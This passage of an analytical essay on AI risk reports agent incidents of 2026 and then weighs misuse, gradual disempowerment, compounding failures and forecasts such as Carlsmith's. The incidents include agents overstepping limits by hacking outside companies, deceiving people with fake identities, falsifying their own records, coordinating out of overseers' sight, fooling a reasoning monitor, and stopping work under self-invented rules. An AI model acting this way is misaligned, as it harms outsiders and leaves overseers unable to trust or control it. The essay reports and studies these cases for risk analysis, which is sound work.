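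The episode also bears on whether copies of a model could find one another and organise unnoticed, as Karnofsky's scenario requires. More than 50 agents at OpenAI joined the board within a few hours of the first message. Over 90 per cent of those active on it during the attack quickly took part, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was unethical and outside the task. About a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in small trials. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people.

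Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to leave the extent of the security breach out of their inquiry, and they don't describe anyone being hurt or losing their savings. The victim was a company with no part in the test. Another reason for caution is that the investigators couldn't read millions of words of records themselves. They used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the reading, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

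The impossible tasks, the missing filters and the generous time limits all pushed the agents towards cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions the reduced safeguards but also calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. That seems right, because the conditions explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why hundreds of them were ready to break into an outside company to find one.

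No one at OpenAI halted the attack. It had largely died down by the morning of 12 July, because the coordinating agents had reached the end of their runs and the others weren't finding anything useful about the scoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, and agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Stuart Russell called the episode a "significant loss of control", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. It doesn't meet the Singapore Consensus definition of loss of control, since OpenAI had a clear way to regain control and did so. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode a major warning shot.

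### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three it found. In each, the prompt set a hacking exercise against a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

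Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised in its reasoning that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security firm, and Mythos 5 used the firm's credentials to reach its database. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. A later search found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

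In July Anthropic argued that these were mainly operational failures because the models had reasonably believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. When researchers restarted the run from various points with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it behaved much the same until the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

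Anthropic admitted that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs only from what it wrote. Summerfield and colleagues had warned against treating a model's words as evidence of human-like scheming, and Anthropic made the opposite mistake by treating them as evidence of human-like innocence.

In all four cases, the agents seem to have pursued their task too far. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to escape oversight. But Mythos 5, whose only aim was to win a hacking exercise, tried to get money to do so, much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted an AI would. It needed to pay for a phone number to open an account, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried credentials for online payment services, without success.

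The conditions were unusually misleading, since the models had orders to attack something, false information about the internet and no list of forbidden targets. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The latter two did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to tell from the 30 per cent figure how they would behave in the real world.

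### Pressure on a software maintainer

The case that looks most like scheming came from AISI itself, a year after Summerfield and colleagues urged caution. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at hacking challenges by seven models in July 2026. AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

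In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages to other people, and some of the messages contained harmful files. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

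Unlike GPT-4's single-sentence lie to the TaskRabbit worker, this was a campaign that lasted for days, and no one had asked for it. AISI attributes it to persistence at a hard task, which is again over-pursuit. Impossible tasks explain less of the behaviour here than in the OpenAI case. In some runs an error in the prompt made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules, but the agent behaved similarly in others where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told it not to deceive people, and AISI hadn't thought that necessary with models trained to behave well. AISI can't say whether or when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the behaviour severe.

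### Disclosures in October and November

Companies found more cases as they searched their records. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public list had reached 19 by mid-October. One agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first blocked its request. Another bought something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. In its written reasoning, the agent asked whether this was permissible and concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

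In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct despite how the agent had obtained them. Such grading may help explain the agent's behaviour, because a grader that doesn't detect cheating rewards it and makes it more likely next time. Bengio suspects that something similar lay behind the Hugging Face attack. Graders can also misbehave, as on 6 October, when one of OpenAI's tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

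Anthropic disclosed the incident that came closest to severely harming an individual. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's agents sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. They also submitted a federal form against instructions and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. A false tip can lead detectives to investigate an innocent person, so a single message might have put someone in jail.

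Google's models may have behaved in the same way. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of reporting by BleepingComputer, describes about 40 agents that probed Epoch AI's live website on 20 October. Some posed as Epoch AI staff. In three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests to a test page that Epoch AI had set up for them. A company called Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to problems that didn't exist and had repeatedly told them never to stop, which explains most of what they did. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

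They do not explain an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent whose working memory had just been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, the Hindustan Times reports. It never ran them, so nobody was harmed, but no assigned task seems to have required them. OpenAI tentatively guesses that they were a side effect of training the model to resist hidden instructions planted in text. If so, the case is closer to Betley's finding than to the Hugging Face attack, because training for one purpose produced harmful behaviour elsewhere.

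In November some users accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage their work. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports that the company denied this. Its spokesman, Edwin Arbus, blamed excessive caution, in which the model makes up rules for itself during a long job and then follows them too strictly. Mythos 5.2 stopped work on open-ended research problems without running an experiment in 63 per cent of moderately difficult sessions. This may be another reason it so rarely left its sandbox, since an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to break rules.

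### Access, direction and stopping

OpenAI's agents got access to the outside world by defeating the company's attempts to isolate them. Anthropic's models had access because of a mistake, and AISI provided it to make the test realistic. Keeping an agent off the internet can therefore fail because of the developer's own errors and decisions as well as the agent's skill.

Agents from at least two companies have repeatedly harmed or tried to harm outsiders to finish a task, sometimes after writing that this was wrong. This is strong evidence of one sort of misalignment and is enough to satisfy the premise about direction. But MIRI's argument depends on AI having a lasting aim to gain power over people, and these cases show no sign of one. The only hints of anything beyond an assigned task are the email scripts and some of the blackmail, and neither affected a real person.

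How often agents behave this way depends heavily on the conditions. At AISI, agents overstepped in one in 12 runs. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, although most of the 141,006 probably never came near a real target. Neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use.

Most of the operators were slow to notice.

| What the agents did in 2026 | Began | Operator noticed |
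|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems | January | August |
| Three other Claude models did the same | April at the earliest | July |
| OpenAI agent spent from a cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July |
| Agents in AISI's tests targeted real people | 25 July | 28 July |

AISI contained its agents within about an hour of the alarm, so they were easy to stop once somebody noticed. Before that, luck or a stranger, such as the maintainer who said no, often limited the harm.

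The companies reply that they had switched off the defences their customers rely on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the attack, and Anthropic says that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three break-ins it studied in depth. The companies ran these tests themselves, with hindsight, but the results are a good reason not to assume that agents on sale to the public would get as far. However, one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it treated the systems as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

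Outsiders can check very little of this. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, compiled by the security company Manifold Security. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident after it began and fully explained the root cause in only 24 per cent of cases. In most of the other cases, there is still only the developer's word for whether the agent was pursuing its task too far or doing something stranger.

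## Harm when the machine has no harmful aim

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something their developer hadn't asked for. But an obedient agent can do as much damage if its user wants it to, and many obedient agents together might cause harm that none of their users wants. In both cases, the premise about direction can be true even though training gave the machines no harmful aim.

### One user with a staff of machines

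In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets and built a program that passed work to Claude, which looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

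Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude had a harmful aim. The attackers told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm to test defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.

Anthropic estimates that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the effort, so each did the work of five to ten people. In some stages, Claude did even more of the work relative to people. Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Copying a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and 5 to 20 minutes of the operator's. At those rates, a person reviewing full-time could handle the work of roughly 18 to 30 copies of Claude.

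However, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented passwords, so people had to check its claims. Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it has a commercial interest in looking capable and vigilant. Stealing secrets can lead to severe harm as defined here, but is not severe harm in itself.

Less capable criminals also benefit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese group's methods had spread to lone individuals. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work when criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

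Some Claude users wanted to build weapons. In Russia, a team, probably of freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select people as targets and detonate without a human decision. A group in northern Yemen managed several copies of Claude like a small engineering team, with one writing guidance software for a rocket, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. If the group had, the weapon could have killed people even if Claude's only aim was to finish its programming tasks.

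Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader set of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the threat the user posed, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year they studied to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded. Most users were still only preparing attacks. While 69 per cent of them used Claude to develop tools such as malware, only 6.5 per cent used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

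The users' technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). This suggests that a user doesn't have to be an expert to get dangerous help from AI.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology is a harder test of whether AI can make up for a lack of skill, because much of the work is manual. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and nobody taught them how to do the work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

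The main measure was whether they could complete three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The virus was a type that doctors use in gene therapy and that is not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

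But the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The bottom of that range would mean that AI made people about a quarter less likely to succeed.

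The success rate was low partly because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not be able to recognise such mistakes. Participants in both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle the equipment.

The espionage campaign and the laboratory trial are hard to compare, though they seem to support opposite conclusions. The hackers were skilled enough to check Claude's work, and Claude could do most of the job itself because all of it happened on computers. The novices in the trial had to carry out every step by hand, with AI only advising them. The hackers also needed only a few successes among 30 targets, whereas the trial compared whole groups. Unlike the trial, the campaign had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same hackers would have breached without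 AI. Because the trial studied novices, it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

The trial also used older models. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last dozen sessions. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it considers today's models much more capable. No research group appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result could also overstate what a novice could do alone, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and participants did not have to set one up or obtain materials.

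### Whether the danger lies in people

One might object that the danger in all these cases comes from people, and that AI is no more to blame than any other tool. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier repeats his earlier view that fear of AI reflects our own society more than it does the future. He doesn't expect AI to cause extinction, but he thinks the risk deserves the same sort of effort as future pandemics.

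Swoboda and colleagues formulate this line of thought as the "argument from human frailty". According to this argument, AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, selfishness and ignorance. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and people have good reasons to do so anyway. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligent machines.

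Swoboda and colleagues reply that some disasters might happen without any obvious failing. Several research groups could each act sensibly and produce results that are dangerous only when somebody combines them. A defender can answer that overlooking the combination is itself a failing. But by that standard, every harm from technology is due to human failings, and the argument no longer helps anyone prevent harm.

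They also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. Leading researchers disagree so much about the dangers of AI that at least one side must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt humanity's ability to judge the risk. Even if human failings deserve most of the attention, the other scenarios should not be neglected.

The objection is weaker still against the claim about human-like powers, because that claim is about what would happen, not who would be to blame. If an AI agent lets a fraudster ruin a thousand people instead of ten, 990 more people are ruined, whoever is responsible. To refute the claim, a critic would have to argue that the fraudster would have found another way, or that AI helps to protect people as much as it helps him. The second argument has some force. Anthropic argues that the skills that help attackers also help defenders, and it used Claude to analyse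 the data from its investigation of the espionage campaign.

The source of the danger affects the remedy. A company can ban a malicious customer, as Anthropic did in these cases, but a ban can't undo what the customer has already learned or built. The Yemeni group already had a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude by the time Anthropic banned it.

### When firms and states stop needing people

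In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe harm that could occur without a hostile machine or a malicious user. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to keep them going. If AI removes that dependence, these institutions may gradually stop serving people's interests.

Firms would probably change first. If an agent can do an accountant's work at a tenth of the cost, a firm that keeps its accountants will have higher costs than its rivals and be under pressure to replace them, even if its managers would rather not. If the same happens in most occupations, people will earn less from work and will no longer be able to pressure employers by striking. Firms make what paying customers want, so they will produce less for former workers and more for wealthy owners, governments and other firms.

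Governments also depend on taxing people's work. In the rich countries of the OECD, taxes on personal income and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue, most of it from wages. If a quarter of that income disappeared because workers went on strike or left the country, a government would lose about an eighth of its revenue. If wages supplied only a tenth of its revenue and AI companies most of the rest, the same protest would cost it one fortieth, so it would have less reason to listen to workers and more to listen to the companies.

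Rulers have also needed people to enforce their orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the parliament building. Armed drones might carry out such an order, although their makers could in principle train them to reject unlawful ones.

Kulveit and colleagues think losses in one area would make losses in another harder to correct. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying against taxes and regulation. If AI also produced most news and entertainment, and many people relied on it for company, people might find it harder to recognise what was happening and organise against it.

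This could happen without anyone wanting it. People might end up poor, or they might live comfortably on whatever the owners of the machines chose to give them. In either case, if they could no longer change the arrangement, most of humanity could suffer a lasting loss of freedom.

### Ownership, votes and courts

People have protections that the horses replaced by engines did not, since they can own property, vote and go to court.

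An accountant who owns shares in AI companies might gain more from their profits than she loses in salary. Many retired people already live partly on investments. But the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares held by households, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent. Ownership would protect most people only if governments spread it much more widely, for example through a public fund that paid everyone a dividend.

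Votes are a stronger protection, because they don't depend on having a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Norway has remained a democracy since it found large oil reserves in 1969, although some political scientists argue that oil money makes rulers less accountable because they don't need to tax their citizens. But Norway still depends on its citizens' work, and pensioners have working children who expect to retire one day. Neither case shows what would happen if hardly anybody's work were needed.

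Courts can protect people whether or not anyone needs their work. But legislatures can change the law, and court orders have little effect if the police or army won't enforce them. Legal protections may help mainly because changing them takes time, during which voters can object.

These objections make a good case that disempowerment isn't inevitable in a well-run democracy, particularly if its citizens act while employers and governments still need them. They are much less reassuring for people under dictatorships or in countries without large AI companies. A garment worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to a machine can't vote for a tax on the American company that profits from the machine.

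### Small damages that compound

In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the electricity company's control room, so the operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Neither the trees nor the fault would have caused this alone, and no one intended it.

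Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through accumulated damage. In this "accumulative" scenario, many different AI systems cause smaller problems in particular parts of society. The problems make one another worse and leave society less able to recover, until an event it might once have withstood causes a permanent collapse. She contrasts this with the usual "decisive" scenario, in which a sudden event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, causes the catastrophe.

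In her example, set in 2040, AI has already spread false information, made surveillance routine, destabilised markets and eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause economic crashes, which cause riots, and distrust hampers efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

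A smaller, hypothetical example shows why earlier damage matters. An electricity company lets AI agents run its network and dismisses most of its engineers, which saves money for years. Meanwhile, people have seen so many fake videos of politicians that they no longer believe official announcements. Then hackers cut the power. The company has too few engineers left to restore it by hand, as Ukraine's engineers did in 2015, so the blackout lasts a week. The government announces that bank deposits are safe, but many people assume the announcement is fake and rush to withdraw their money, which puts the banks in real danger.

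A simple calculation shows how such damage compounds. Suppose that an attack leads to war only if it causes a long blackout, the blackout causes a financial crash, the crash causes mass unrest, and the unrest leads to war. If each step has a 20 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching war is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016

or one in 625. If earlier damage doubles the chance of each step to 40 per cent, the chance of war is 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, or about one in 39. Each step has become twice as likely, and the final result sixteen times as likely.

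Even in the second case, the chain stops before war about 97 per cent of the time. Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that humanity has survived and recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. But the pandemic is also evidence against her reply, because world output passed its 2019 level again within two years. Connections between countries also let them send each other vaccines, fuel or engineers.

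Another objection is that nobody can track so many small effects well enough to predict a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh agrees that the effects are complex and says regulators should watch for warning signs, as financial regulators do with banks. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't provide the probability of a catastrophe. Modest changes to the guesses in the calculation above change the answer sixteenfold.

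Severe harm short of a permanent collapse is much easier to establish. A winter storm that cut off electricity to millions of Texans in February 2021 killed 246 people by the state's count, so a chain of failures could kill hundreds even if it stopped at the first step.

### Which of these harms need a human-like machine

Gradual disempowerment depends most on machines that can act in the world as people do. Firms and governments would stop needing people only if machines could do nearly all the work people now do for them, including dealing with customers, managing staff and enforcing orders. A collection of specialised tools might eventually do all this, but each tool that still needed a person to run it would leave that person some bargaining power.

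Misuse depends only partly on an AI's ability to act in the world as people do. The espionage campaign needed an agent that could work for hours with little supervision, as a skilled employee would. But a narrow tool can also be dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI system for designing medicines propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. That system couldn't hold a conversation or buy anything, and a chemist would still have had to make the substances. An agent that could order the ingredients and hire a laboratory might remove some of those obstacles.

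Of these kinds of harm, accumulated damage depends least on human-like machines. The alarm software in Ohio had no general intelligence, and programs that only trade shares or generate fake videos could contribute to a similar chain of failures. Agents that act as people do could make the damage worse, especially if they replaced the people who know how to repair things. But much of the danger would remain without such agents, so it supports concern about AI in general more than the claim that human-like powers would cause severe harm.

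## How likely severe harm is

Nobody has built an AI system with all the powers in the claim, so there is no record of how often such systems do harm. Forecasters therefore either split the danger into steps and estimate each one, or ask many people for an overall judgment. The figures from both methods are opinions, and most are about extinction or humanity permanently losing control, which are far worse than the harm needed for the claim to be true.

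### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?". He considered systems that can make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems would be more capable than the remote worker in the claim. Carlsmith listed six conditions that would all have to be true by 2070 for such systems to cause an existential catastrophe, and estimated how likely each was, assuming the earlier ones were true.

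| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
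| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final result is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent.

For the claim about severe harm, it makes more sense to stop after the fourth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage, nearly 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year, would probably ruin or kill a great many people even if humanity soon regained control. Carlsmith's values put the chance that all four premises hold at about 14 per cent. The claim also assumes that the systems exist. If they are feasible, the first factor drops out, and the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65, or about 21 per cent.

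The 21 per cent figure is still well short of "probably", but it covers only damage from systems that seek power against their makers' intentions. It leaves out criminal use of obedient systems, accidents, and any disaster that costs less than a trillion dollars. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's estimates should therefore put the chance of severe harm of some kind above 21 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the probability given to each premise. If all six premises have a 90 per cent chance, the product is 53 per cent, but at 50 per cent each it is under 2 per cent. Reviewers of the report who used their own numbers got results ranging from 0.00002 per cent (Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Soares). By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to above 10 per cent. Doubling the probability of a single premise, such as the 40 per cent for the third, would be enough to produce that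 increase.

### Whether multiplying stages lowers the answer

Yudkowsky argues that splitting a claim into stages can make almost anything look unlikely, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump an even chance at each stage and concluded that he had about a 2 per cent chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

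One problem is that a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the next three should be higher. People also hesitate to call any stage 95 per cent likely, and six cautious estimates multiply to a very low number. There may also be other ways to reach the same end. Lawsen makes this point about Carlsmith's report in an Alignment Forum post, arguing that AI could lead to existential catastrophe by several routes, some of which don't fit neatly into a traditional forecast.

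The first problem can make a large difference. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), the source of the two-premise argument mentioned earlier, describes four layers of safety. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people might ban the research, the systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity survives if any one layer holds. If each layer has an even chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is about 6 per cent.

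Now suppose that the world is equally likely to be careful, so that each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing, or careless, so that each has a 90 per cent chance. Every layer still has an even chance of failing overall. But the chance that all four fail is

½ × 0.1⁴ + ½ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.33

which is five times as high. A forecaster who works in stages can get this right, but only by estimating a 50 per cent chance that the first layer fails, 82 per cent for the second once the first has failed, then 89 and 90 per cent. Few people's estimates would rise that steeply.

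Defenders of the method can reply that Carlsmith's estimates are already conditional on the earlier premises, so a reader who thinks he adjusted them too little can raise them and still multiply. Judging a whole story at once has its own bias, because added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break down. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break after an invasion.

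Splitting the argument into stages can also bias the estimate upwards. If somebody lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an even chance, the risk of catastrophe comes out at 98 per cent, so it helps to do the calculation both ways. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington and colleagues, 2026) lays out a tree of possible routes to catastrophe, in which readers enter their own probabilities and see which assumptions change the total most. People can use it to find where they disagree, though not to settle who is right.

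Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give no overall probability and reject a single formula for every route. They distinguish outcomes that come through a catastrophe from permanent disempowerment, which can begin without one. On the catastrophe route, an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread, people fail to intervene, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Disempowerment can instead happen gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, until people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

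Carlsmith's fifth and sixth premises combine these routes, since humanity could lose power violently or quietly. Assessing the routes separately matters because evidence about one step may be irrelevant to another. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence that people can be slow to intervene, but they are not evidence of whether survivors of a global catastrophe could recover, which is one of the main obstacles in the RAND study. Severe harm to some people requires only the early steps of the catastrophe route.

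Sienicki and Sienicki also express a worry common to several routes to harm as an equation, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that matter, and C_control for people's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt AI. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the equation doesn't provide a measure of danger. A growing gap also need not mean that control is inadequate, because people may have started with more control than they needed.

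### Surveys

In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. It invited people who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals, and about 15 per cent of them, 2,778 people, took part. Different participants received different versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

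| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered each version of the question, so no participant contradicted themselves, but mentioning control seems to have raised the answers. The researchers' answers about timing were also inconsistent. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that machines would do so for every occupation only by 2116.

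The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Only 15 per cent of those contacted responded, so the results may overrepresent people who find such questions interesting or alarming. Expertise in building AI also does not imply expertise in forecasting what society will do with it.

In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported the answers of 241 language models to the first version of the question. Almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. More reasoning barely changed their estimates. The answers are weak evidence about the risk because the models learned from much of the same human writing, so they can't count as 241 independent experts.

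In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 80 experts on global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions about events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The institute counted a fall in population to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. The median estimates that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people today) within a five-year period before 2100 were 12 per cent for AI experts and 2.1 per cent for superforecasters.

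The superforecasters and experts had months to exchange arguments, but the gap between their estimates barely narrowed. Superforecasters' records cover questions that resolve within a few years, so it is uncertain how well their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. Some of the experts came from communities already worried about these risks. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025.

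A smaller project by the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After weeks of reading and debate, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The groups looked for questions whose answers might settle their disagreement before 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but the answer was likely to close only a small part of the gap. They disagreed mostly about how the world works over longer periods, so events like those of 2026 may not lead them to agree.

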